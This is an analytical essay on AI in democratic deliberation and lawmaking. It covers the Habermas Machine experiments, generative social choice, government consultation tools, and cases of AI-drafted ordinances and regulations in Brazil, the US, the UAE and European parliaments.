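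In a typical session, five people spent about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each had five minutes to write an opinion, with reasons. One language model then wrote many statements based on the five opinions. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each of the five would rank the statements. The system used these predictions as votes in a simulated election to decide which statements to show the group.

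The five then ranked the statements they saw, and each wrote a critique of the winner. The system used the critiques to write and select revised statements in the same way. The participants ranked these too, then chose between the first winner and the revised winner.

The simulated election can favour a compromise that few people would rank first. Suppose five residents discuss quiet hours and the model writes three candidates: quiet from ten every night (A), quiet from midnight in August and from eleven the rest of the year (B), and a scooter ban with no fixed hour (C).

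| Predicted ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residents | A | B | C |
| Two residents | C | B | A |
| One resident | B | A | C |

B wins despite having the fewest first places, because the voting rule compares the candidates in pairs. Three of the five residents prefer B to A, and a different three prefer B to C. The rule also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters because a model can easily write the same compromise in a dozen wordings.

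The result depends on the predictions. If the fifth resident really prefers A to B, A should win, but the group may see the wrong statement. The participants' own vote can correct this error only if the statements they see include a better one.

### Comparison with human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited online. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

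The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. Participants endorsed them more strongly even after the analysis accounted for length. A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer and better at expressing the majority's view. The panel found no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions, or in whether they included the minority's view.

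A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and the mediators were not professionals. This comparison also had no critique round, so it doesn't show how a good human mediator would do after hearing objections. The machine's practical advantage is speed, since it wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators needed several minutes.

The critiques improved the text. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, between 64% and 68% preferred the revised statement to the first one. People may like a text better after working on it, so Tessler and colleagues had another 245 participants write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which received the critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher.

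### Whether groups became less divided

To measure division, Tessler and colleagues asked participants before and after the session whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high", and calculated:

group agreement = difference between the share who agree and the share who disagree

If three people out of five agree and two disagree, the group agreement score is 60% − 40% = 20 points. If one of the two changes sides, it rises to 60. On average, the score increased by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

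Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this change. Another 372 participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their group agreement stayed the same. An exploratory analysis found that views converged about as much when groups preferred the human mediator's statement as when they preferred the AI's, so mediation itself may matter more than whether a human or an AI does it.

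Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They discussed nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. There was some evidence that views moved in a common direction on five of the nine. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

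These shifts would be worrying if the machine's leanings had caused them. Tessler and colleagues found no statistically significant link between how far its statements leaned towards a position and how many people moved to that position. This counts against a large bias but doesn't rule out a small one. Unlike members of an ordinary citizens' assembly, participants heard no experts, and the machine did not check facts. If all five members of a group wrongly believed that bars cause most of the town's noise, the machine could have produced a popular statement that blamed the bars.

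### How much weight minorities received

Tessler and colleagues used another program to convert each opinion and group statement into numbers and place it on a line between agreement and disagreement. They could then estimate how much weight w the minority had in each statement:

statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight was 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. On a scale where the minority's position is 0 and the majority's is 1, the text would have moved from 0.71 to 0.64. This is probably because the first statement appealed to the majority, the minority objected, and the revised statement reflected those objections.

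The participants' own views shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and minorities in 20% to 26%. A minority could therefore get more than its share of the text and still lose members. The measure also places each opinion on a single scale, so two residents who want quiet from 10 p.m. would have the same position even if one has a sick child and the other is worried about house prices.

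Minority opinions seem to be represented less well in summaries of much larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked people in the United States about tariffs and about how AI had changed their lives, and had models summarise 1,000 opinions on each question. Every model was worse at representing opinions that participants themselves considered minority ones. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that the order in which a model receives opinions also affects its summary. These were ordinary summaries, without the Habermas Machine's simulated election or critiques, which may explain part of the difference. A town that pastes 1,000 letters into a chatbot would get something closer to an ordinary summary.

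### Criticism of the Habermas Machine

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the machine's purpose. The machine always ends with a group statement, which he thinks prevents a group from concluding that its positions are irreconcilable. He also thinks the designers misread Habermas, who held that people arguing honestly must be open to agreement but need not reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from Volpe. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* adds that the designers treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked.

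Noema's point is only partly right, because Tessler and colleagues trained the system to write statements people would endorse and separately measured how people's views changed. They also reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. "We all want the scooters gone, but we disagree about ten o'clock or midnight" would be a useful statement for a council. A high endorsement rating doesn't distinguish such a statement from one too vague to offend anyone.

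Palomo Hernández's other main objection is that participants write and vote alone. Nobody has to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it, so the process lacks the public exchange of reasons that deliberative theorists value. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* likewise calls for AI to strengthen the human relationships involved in deliberation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that private mediation gives people little chance to build trust or empathy, although it may make them more candid. They consider it an open question whether a policy needs such trust to last. Such trust probably matters more for the noise ordinance than for most of the questions in the experiment, since the town relies on neighbours to turn the music down when asked.

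The Habermas Machine also gives everyone's predicted ranking the same weight. Spang and Coeckelbergh object to this in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. The machine's designers note in a 2026 essay that the voting rule can be changed to give some people more influence, but somebody would still have to measure each person's stake, as with proportional votes on the river.

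Equal weights are also fair only if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone, and they may not be. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo trained six models on the choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies. The best model predicted about 77% of the choices of people who were not in its training data. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without. Those models are now old and relied on demographic facts, whereas the Habermas Machine uses a person's written opinion. The Machine's errors could still follow a similar pattern, especially if some participants find it harder to write a clear paragraph. The 2026 essay suggests showing people the system's predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes.

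Trust in machines may also have influenced the results. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design and thought it was objective. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. An experiment that varied what people believed about who wrote the statements could show how much this trust affected the results.

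Politics also involves organised factions with power and interests to defend, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that deliberative approaches tend to assume away the competition between them. Five strangers paid a little for an hour online have no reason to hold out against a compromise, but a bar owners' association might reject every one because it expects to do better by lobbying the mayor.

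No independent team seems to have published a repeat of the experiments, and the 2026 essay contains no new experiment, but it does discuss how to include more people. The experiments used groups of up to five. Tessler and colleagues warn that the same method might produce bland statements for a large, varied population, and that a synthesis of 1,000 opinions would be hard to check. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The AI would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. Residents could check the text at each level, which would make it easier to find where a complaint was dropped. However, a view held by one person at every table could be lost at the first stage.

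### A fair short list of statements

A synthesis can also consist of several statements that contradict one another. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for turning many written opinions into a short list of statements. Ordinary voting theory starts with a fixed set of options, but this method uses a language model to write new ones and to predict how well each captures each person's view.

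They also define what makes such a list fair. Suppose there are n people and k statements. Each person is paired with one statement, and each statement stands for an equal share of the people, n/k. The list satisfies "balanced justified representation" if such a pairing exists and no group of people has the following complaint:

- the group has at least n/k members
- some possible statement would score θ or more with every member
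- every member's own statement scores below θ

Suppose a list of five statements must represent 100 residents of the river town, so each statement stands for 20 people. Twenty market gardeners would each give "Gardens that people live from get water before lawns" at least 8 out of 10. If the list pairs all 20 with statements they would score below 8, it is unfair to them. The comparison includes every statement anyone could write, even those no resident submitted.

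The protection is weak for a group of 20, the minimum size, because its complaint fails if even one member's statement scores 8. Larger groups are better protected. A complaint needs only 20 dissatisfied gardeners, so in a group of 40, at most 19 could be paired with a statement scoring below 8, and at least 21 would be well represented. A group of 19 gets no guarantee. With ten statements, the minimum size would fall to ten people, but the councillors would have more to read.

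Fish and colleagues prove that a simple procedure always produces a fair list if the model's answers are perfect. For the 100 residents, it would find the statement whose 20th-highest score is as high as possible. It would pair that statement with the 20 people who like it best, then repeat the search with the remaining 80.

Suppose the 20 gardeners had a valid complaint. At the start of the round in which the procedure first set one of them aside, all 20 were still available, so it could have chosen the gardeners' statement, which all 20 scored 8 or more. It chose a statement that did at least as well, so everyone it set aside in that round, including the first gardener, scored the chosen statement 8 or more. The complaint therefore fails.

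The theorem assumes a model that can find the best of all possible statements and knows exactly how every resident would score each one. No real model can do this. The basic procedure also requires the model to read everyone's opinions at once. Fish and colleagues show that the model can work from samples instead, but only if people's preferences have enough structure. They defend the perfect model as a useful starting point because the proof will remain valid as models improve, and experiments can measure how close a given model comes to it.

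A follow-up by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), also called *Generative Social Choice*, allows for errors by the model. The guarantee weakens as these errors grow, because a group must be larger before it can complain and its members must be worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that errors raise the minimum group size by half and add a margin of one point. The gardeners could then complain only if there were 30 of them, they all scored their current statements below 7, and they would all give another statement an 8.

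The follow-up also limits the total length of the list instead of the number of statements, which keeps a small group from appearing as large as a big one. If nine people out of ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, giving the two views equally long statements would be misleading. Under the stricter definition, the majority's view would get 90 words of a 100-word list. Boehmer and colleagues tested their version with GPT-4o on drug reviews and on opinions about city improvements, and it did better than four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality.

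In the original pilot, 100 US residents wrote their views on abortion policy, and the system produced five statements. Fish and colleagues then recruited another 100 people and matched 20 of them to each statement. Eighty-four of the new participants said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. This is encouraging for such a divisive subject, and using new participants makes it a better test than asking the people whose opinions the system had read. But each person judged only one of the five statements, so someone who felt perfectly represented could still have rejected the other four. The pilot also didn't require participants to agree on a law.

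### One text or several

A council can't enact five conflicting statements about water. It eventually needs one text, and the Habermas Machine's format is closer to that. However, a single synthesis can make a dispute look resolved when residents have only agreed on a phrase such as "a fair share of the river". The clerk could then ask a model to draft an ordinance from that phrase, and the model's default values would settle the dispute.

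A list of conflicting statements would show the council that it still has a choice to make. Fish and colleagues required each person to have one statement that captures their view well. They considered counting partial agreement with several statements instead, but concluded that this would favour vague and inoffensive ones. However, a list can make residents seem more divided than they are. If the five statements differ about lawns but all accept a limit on the campsite, the council should also be told about that agreement.

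The two methods could therefore be useful at different stages. A list of views could help while the council is still deciding what the rule should do. Once it has decided, residents could criticise a single draft and a model could propose revisions, as in the Habermas Machine. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on an actual ordinance.

Both methods require work from residents. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. People who work nights may be the ones who skip the second round, and without them the synthesis will be less representative, however well the model writes it.

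### Britain's water review

Real consultations are much larger than the experiments. During an independent review of the British water sector in 2025, officials used a government tool called Consult to sort responses into themes. According to government figures reported by Tech Policy Press, it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government estimates that using the tool widely could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

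Twenty-two hours is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read all 50,000. They could have checked a sample, or whether the themes made sense. Both checks are useful but would probably miss a rare error. If one engineer had reported that a certain type of pump fails in dry weather, the tool might have filed her letter under "infrastructure" with thousands of general complaints about old pipes. A reader who knew about pumps would have noticed its importance. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies the British parliament, told Tech Policy Press that people still need to check whether the themes and sentiment are accurate. She also wants officials to declare when and how they use such tools.

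The government's figures cover speed and cost, but not whether any response changed a rule. Consult only sorted the evidence. The reviewers then wrote the recommendations, which included abolishing Ofwat, the sector's economic regulator. Ministers and parliament would still have to turn those into law. Measuring how much the public contributed would require comparing the reviewers' plans before and after they saw the themes, and asking why they made each change.

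### Taiwan's assembly on online fraud

The link between a consultation and a statute is clearer in Taiwan, where the government had already used the voting platform Polis for national policy. In March 2024, the Ministry of Digital Affairs texted 200,000 randomly selected phone numbers to ask how the country should deal with fraudulent online advertising. Many of the advertisements used celebrities' faces to sell false investments. About 450 people then discussed possible measures in small online groups, where software moderated the conversation and AI helped to summarise it.

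The legislature passed an anti-fraud law in July 2024. It requires large advertising platforms to disclose who is behind an advertisement, and a platform that fails to act on a known fraud can become liable for victims' losses. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the assembly, has said that participants supported both ideas.

The match in content and the short interval make it plausible that the assembly influenced the law. But Taiwan's government had been tightening its rules on online fraud before the assembly met, and it might have proposed the same duties anyway. The assembly could also have influenced the law without changing its wording, by giving politicians the confidence to impose duties on large foreign companies, and comparing drafts would not reveal this. It is also hard to separate AI's contribution from that of random selection and discussion, which citizens' assemblies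 used long before language models existed.

### Bowling Green's plan for growth

In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding Warren County asked residents what they wanted the area to be like in 25 years. The county expects its population to roughly double by 2050. Over about a month, nearly 8,000 people took part on Polis. By the organisers' count, they submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort the ideas by topic and summarise where people agreed.

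Participation was very high for a local consultation, but the consultation informed a long-term plan and not an ordinance, so residents had no draft rule to change. Officials can learn what to work on from broad support for more medical specialists or for new uses for empty shops, but not what zoning limit to set or who would pay. As with the public principles for a chatbot, people find it easier to agree on an aim than on a rule that puts it into practice. The participants were also volunteers, so even 8,000 of them might differ from the residents who didn't take part.

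A council that wants to know whether a consultation changed its ordinance could keep three documents: the draft before the consultation, the synthesis, and the draft afterwards with a reason for each change. If 40 residents objected to a 10 p.m. limit, anyone could see the connection if the new draft moved it to midnight, and the council would have to explain why if it kept the limit at ten. The documents would also show changes no resident asked for, which a model may introduce when it rewrites a whole text to include one amendment.

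### Comments that machines write

Models can write submissions as well as sort them. In 2019, Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, and submitted them through the federal government's website. They made up more than half of all the comments. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew them. People who tried to tell such comments from human ones did about as well as chance, and current models write far better than his did.

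Residents in Britain can already use an AI tool to object to planning applications. Tech Policy Press warns that foreign states could also flood a consultation with plausible submissions and drown out real ones. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) warns that hostile input can bias a synthesis as well as add to the volume of submissions.

The harm done by a flood of replies depends partly on how officials use them. If they count them, 5,000 machine-written letters against a midnight limit could outweigh 300 from residents. If they look for reasons and facts, the 5,000 letters may contain only three arguments, and a clerk can check each one once. A tool that groups similar replies helps with this, provided its report doesn't present the size of a group as a measure of public support. But even officials who look only for reasons could miss a good one among thousands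 of invented stories.

Removing all machine-written replies would be a mistake, even if officials could identify them. A seasonal worker who speaks little of the local language might use a model to explain that he sleeps during the day and the morning deliveries wake him. His reply is sincere and gives the council new information. To count replies, officials need to know whether each one comes from a real person and whether that person has replied only once.

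Chris Schmitz, the researcher who called current tools patches, suggests letting each citizen "say one thing". This would limit flooding but requires officials to check identities. Some residents would then keep quiet, such as a waiter who wants to complain about the bar where he works. A council could check identities and hide names from those reading the replies, but the waiter would have to trust it to do so. Random selection, as in Taiwan, avoids much of the flooding problem because sending many messages doesn't get anyone invited. But it excludes most people who want to speak, so a council might use an invited group to learn how widely residents share a view and an open consultation to find reasons it has missed.

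## Legislatures and agencies that have drafted rules with AI

Some governments and many individual legislators have had an AI model write all or part of a rule. Five questions make these cases easier to compare: who set the aim, what the AI wrote, who checked it, whether anyone disclosed its use before the decision, and whether anyone measured how well the rule fit local norms.

| | Who set the aim | What the AI writes | Who checks it | Disclosure before the decision | Local fit measured |
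|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre, Brazil | One councillor | A whole ordinance | Council committees | No | No known study |
| US Department of Transportation | Its leadership | Draft regulations | Agency staff | Not known | No known study |
| Virginia | The governor | Suggestions for cutting rules | State agencies | The governor announced the programme | No known study |
| United Arab Emirates | The cabinet | Suggested changes to laws | Not clear | The government announced the programme | Planned, from government data |
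| US House of Representatives | Members and their staff | Bills or parts of bills | The House's drafting lawyers | Rare | No known study |
| European Parliament | Individual members | Amendments | Members, staff and the Parliament's lawyers | Optional for members | No known study |

Most of the evidence comes from journalists, who usually learn about a case because somebody boasts or complains.

### A water-meter ordinance in Porto Alegre

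In 2023, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre charged property owners for a new water meter when thieves stole the old one. Councillor Ramiro Rosário heard complaints about this for months, according to The Brasilians, a bilingual newspaper. In June he asked ChatGPT in one sentence for a municipal law forbidding the water department to charge owners for these replacements. He specified that the bill should come from the legislature, not the executive, which matters in Brazil because only the executive may propose certain kinds of bill.

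The aim was therefore Rosário's, and it came from residents, but ChatGPT contributed more than the wording. Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* reports that it answered in about 15 seconds with a justification and eight subsections. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that ChatGPT also suggested a 30-day deadline for replacing a stolen meter, and free water for the owner if the department missed it. Rosário had asked only about who should pay for the meter. A deadline with a penalty also affects how the department organises its repair crews and who bears the loss when they are late.

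Rosário presented the text to his 35 colleagues without changing a word or telling them where it came from, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Journal. Several committees approved it, the full council passed it unanimously in October, and the mayor signed it. NDTV's *This City Passed World's First AI-Drafted Law Written By ChatGPT* (2023) reports that it took effect on 23 November and that Rosário revealed its origin six days later. The committees could have amended any provision, but councillors may spend less time on a deadline in the text if they assume a colleague has thought about it than if they know a chatbot suggested it.

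The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, at first called this a "dangerous precedent" (Business Today, 2023). Rosário told the Associated Press that the proposal wouldn't even have reached a vote if he had revealed its origin. If he was right, his colleagues would have cared that AI wrote it, even if authorship should not matter. By not telling them, he kept them from taking that into account, though they might have rejected a good ordinance for a poor reason.

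The unanimous vote is weak evidence of how well models draft laws. Rosário deliberately chose a dull subject that would pass easily, according to a Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. If the council had rejected the proposal, theft victims would have kept paying for new meters, which few councillors would want to defend. The model also saved little time overall, since the bill took 15 seconds to write and about four months to pass.

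The complaints show that the ordinance addressed a local problem. To judge how well it fits the city, someone would need to know how long owners now wait for a new meter and whether the department has raised everyone's bills to cover the cost. Nobody seems to have published this information.

### Faster regulations at the US Department of Transportation

The US Department of Transportation wanted to use AI to write regulations faster. ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six staff members. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting that Gemini, Google's language model, should produce a draft rule in no more than 20 minutes. He wanted a rule to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, whereas complex federal regulations can take months or years to write. Zerzan said the department did not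 need a perfect rule, or even a very good one, only one that was "good enough."

More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. According to one of them, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He took a topic from the audience, typed some keywords and got a document that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, which a US agency uses to announce a planned regulation. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the text for the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people would have to obey.

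US law requires federal rules to rest on reasoned decision-making, and agencies explain their reasons in the preamble. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into the preambles of these documents as "word salad". A preamble written by Gemini may contain plausible reasons that nobody at the agency considered when choosing the rule, and the department would then have to defend those reasons in court.

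Staff, some with decades of experience, objected that writing rules takes knowledge of the subject and of existing law. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, so a mistake could kill people. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department also had fewer people to catch mistakes, because it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys.

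The plan's supporters can answer that staff would still check each draft and that the public can usually comment on a proposed rule before it takes effect. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, told ProPublica that trying the tools makes sense but calls for a lot of scepticism. Staff checks give less protection when each person has more drafts to review. If a lawyer who used to spend 200 days on one rule must review ten drafts in that time, each draft gets 20 days. That may be enough for a routine change to a form, but a rule on pipeline pressure could need engineers and site visits. Zerzan's phrase "We're flooding the zone" suggests that leaders wanted many more rules, not only more time to examine each one.

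By January 2026, the US Department of Transportation had used AI to draft one rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, according to an employee briefed on it. The rule was still unpublished, so outsiders could not see how much the staff had changed the draft.

### Programmes in Virginia and the United Arab Emirates

Virginia has used AI mainly to look for rules it could cut. In July 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered all state agencies to use a tool from Vulcan Technologies, as part of an effort to reduce regulation by one-third. Transformer reports that the tool scans regulations and guidance documents for parts the agencies could streamline. The company says the tool can also generate new legal text with supporting citations.

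Cutting a rule changes what people must do, so a tool that suggests cuts helps shape what the rules require. Suppose one rule requires farms to post well-water test results in three languages and another requires them to send the results to the state. A search for duplicates might flag the posting rule, even though the posted notices are the only version seasonal workers see. Virginia's target of cutting one-third gives an agency a reason to accept the suggestion, and the cut would count as a success. Even if the state meets its target, the total won't show which cuts the tool suggested or whether anyone missed the rules that were removed.

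It can be hard to establish who uses these tools. Transformer reported that, according to Vulcan, the US Department of Education was also a user. In a comment below the article, signed by chief executive Tanner Jones, Vulcan denied working with the department.

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a more ambitious programme, a Regulatory Intelligence Office that is to connect the country's laws with court rulings and data from public services. The Schneier on Security essay that criticised the secrecy in Porto Alegre was a response to this plan. It reports that the AI would regularly suggest changes to the law and that the government expects to issue legislation up to 70% faster. The government later published a white paper on the approach, but a law the office helped draft, with a record of the changes people made to it, would be much better evidence.

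The plan is unusual because the government also wants to track how laws affect people and the economy. This could reveal a poor fit that other governments would miss. If fines for late licence renewals rose sharply in one city, for example, the system could suggest a longer deadline. But such data can't establish democratic endorsement. A foreign worker who pays an unfair fine because he fears losing his visa would look like successful enforcement. The country's Federal National Council is largely advisory, and about nine in ten residents are foreigners with no vote.

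### What legislators and their staff use AI for

Legislators have also used models in more modest ways. In 2023 the California congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT, which he disclosed from the start. It expressed support for Congress focusing on AI and required nothing of anyone, so it was mainly a demonstration.

Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, used AI models to research a bill about data held by the state. Like many state legislators, she has no office or paid staff. She told the publication Transformer that the models helped her examine how other states protect such data and led her to a law called the State Information Practices Act. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and introduced a bill based on California's law. Her bill is a legal transplant, and because she knew its source,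 she could ask people with experience of the original.

In South Dakota, Representative Kent Roe runs all his bill drafts through xAI's Grok model. News From The States reports that he thinks it is important to ask a question more than once and cross-check the answers to get trustworthy results. Repeating a question can expose a model that is guessing, but not a default it returns every time, such as a 10 p.m. noise limit. Roe would still need a person or a written source to check against.

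The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative members of the US House, built a more specialised tool. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the tool helped the group prepare a proposal for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. A budget procedure lets the Senate pass some bills with a simple majority instead of 60 votes, but under the Byrd Rule each provision must affect the budget. The tool searches documents and generates text meant to satisfy that rule. The group disclosed the tool and chose the political aim itself. Text that satisfies the rule is legally correct in one respect, but the cuts may still not suit the places they affect.

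Surveys suggest that such uses are spreading. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves lawmakers and staff in every US state, found that 20% of legislative staff used AI at work in 2024 and 44% in 2025. These percentages don't show how many staff draft with it. According to The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, AI users surveyed in 2024 mentioned research, bill tracking and analysis as well as early drafting. *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by State Legislatures* (Clark, 2024), a presentation on the organisation's surveys, defined AI broadly, as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so someone who only uses AI to search old bills might have answered yes. Pluribus News (2025) reports that most states have no official policy on how staff may use generative AI.

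### Errors in drafts for the US House

The House's Office of the Legislative Counsel sees many AI-written drafts before they become bills. Politico reported that fixing these drafts takes longer than writing them from scratch, but it relied on one person who has advised the office for that claim. According to The Next Web, Politico interviewed eight current and former officials with experience of the office, and its sources described several kinds of error.

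Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said AI has trouble telling whether money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Suppose a bill offers families $1,000 for childcare. If it is a deduction, a family that pays tax at 20% saves $200. If it is a credit, the family saves $1,000, provided it owes at least that much tax. A family that owes no tax gets nothing from a deduction or an ordinary credit, but would get $1,000 from a grant. The choice of term can therefore determine whether the bill helps poor families, even if its sponsor sees the choice as merely technical.

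Definitions can also exclude people. If a bill defines "state" as one of the 50 states, it can shut Washington, DC, and tribal nations out of a federal programme. This drafting error is also an error of local fit, because the text works in most of the country, where readers would have no reason to notice the problem, but fails in particular places.

Wrong citations are a third problem. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, compared them to software bugs. A citation can look normal and point to the wrong section, so someone has to look up each one. The House's tool for showing how a bill would change current law avoids some of this risk. It returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence, whereas general chatbots often give an answer anyway.

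The number of attorneys in the office who look for these errors has risen by 59% since the Congress of 2019 and 2020, but their average experience has fallen by 22%. In the last full Congress they prepared 30,494 bills, and members introduced about a third as many. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke (2025) asked Congress for $18.4 million to run the office in fiscal year 2026. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the comparison tool, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with commercial AI but the office's lawyers can't. The office has started to evaluate Microsoft's Copilot for work such as legal research.

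Some of the harm may occur before a draft reaches the lawyers. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* reports that staff who draft with AI know their own bills less well. If so, they will find it harder to tell a lawyer what the sponsor wants, and the lawyer may have to guess whether the word "credit" was deliberate.

These accounts show that AI drafts contain serious errors. But they come from a former head of the office and a few others who have worked with it, who describe kinds of error without counting them or saying which model versions produced them. Newer models may make fewer errors. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for AI drafts or for those that inexperienced staff wrote themselves, and people made some of the same errors, such as confusing deductions with credits, before chatbots existed.

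### Undisclosed use in Britain and Sweden

House staff tend not to mention that they use AI, and one told Politico that it still feels taboo. In June 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna drew criticism for an amendment summary generated with Claude. She said she had not used AI for the amendment itself and that most staff use it. Researchers can't measure this use by asking alone, so some have looked for traces of AI in the texts.

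Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, studied written statements from the British parliament and motions from Sweden's. A motion is a proposal by members of parliament. The researchers took 1,400 texts per country from before 2022, when modern chatbots were not yet publicly available. They had a model summarise each text and then write a new one from the summary, as a busy politician might. A program learned to tell the two sets apart by giving every word and two-word phrase a weight. The starting weight was:

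weight = (uses in AI texts − uses in human texts) / (uses in AI texts + uses in human texts)

A word that appeared 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones would start with a weight of (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5. After adjusting the weights in training, the program added the weights of a new text's words and phrases to a constant and classified the text as AI-written if the total was zero or more. Anyone can inspect the weights, which Suvanto and colleagues consider important because a false accusation could damage a politician's reputation.

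They applied the program to whole texts and then to single paragraphs, leaving out paragraphs that were short or uncertain.

| | Whole text classified as AI-written | At least one paragraph classified as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Britain, 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| Britain, 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Britain, 2026 (to 29 April) | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
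| Sweden, 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 (to 13 April) | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The whole-text figures for Sweden are the strongest evidence of growing use, because the program wrongly flagged only one Swedish text from the 2021–22 session and the later sessions contain thousands of motions. The British whole-text figure for 2026 is much less certain. The sample averages about 66 statements a month, so 2.1% of four months' statements is only about six texts.

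The paragraph figures need more caution, because the program has more chances to make a mistake in a text with many paragraphs. If it wrongly flagged just 0.2% of paragraphs, it would still flag about 2.4% of 12-paragraph statements. The British rate also rose by more than a percentage point in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only in late November that year, so something else must explain most of that rise, perhaps chance or a change in official style. The increase since then is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but 15.5% is not a precise estimate of the share of statements that contain AI-written text.

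Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model" and found no disclosure in any of them, though a politician could have disclosed the use elsewhere, such as on a website. They call the lack of disclosure an egregious violation of official guidelines, but acknowledge that none of the guidelines is binding. "Egregious" seems too strong for some of the cases the program may have flagged, because the program can't distinguish a minister who let a model choose a policy's content from one who wrote the policy and had a model rewrite the paragraphs.

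Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reported that researchers had found AI-written text in up to 15% of parliamentary speeches in Britain and Sweden. The study covered British written statements and Swedish motions, not speeches or laws, and the 15% is the share of British statements with at least one paragraph flagged as AI-written. British ministers make most of these statements to inform parliament. Swedish motions are closer to lawmaking, but they are only proposals, and most fail.

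### Disclosure rules in the European Parliament and elsewhere

Some of the guidelines that Suvanto and colleagues cite call for disclosing the use of AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union tells parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used. Under British guidance, government employees should make clear when they have used generative AI to create content. Neither guideline includes a penalty, and Transformer reports that no regulation requires legislative text to be written by a person.

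The European Parliament has required its staff to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but its members don't have to say when AI helped them write an amendment, a question or a speech. Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, reports that officials now see a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which refer to laws that don't exist. In November 2026 Metsola, the Parliament's president, told members that drafting an amendment with AI can't replace debate with colleagues. She also said people should know when lawmakers have used AI, so that voters can hold them to account.

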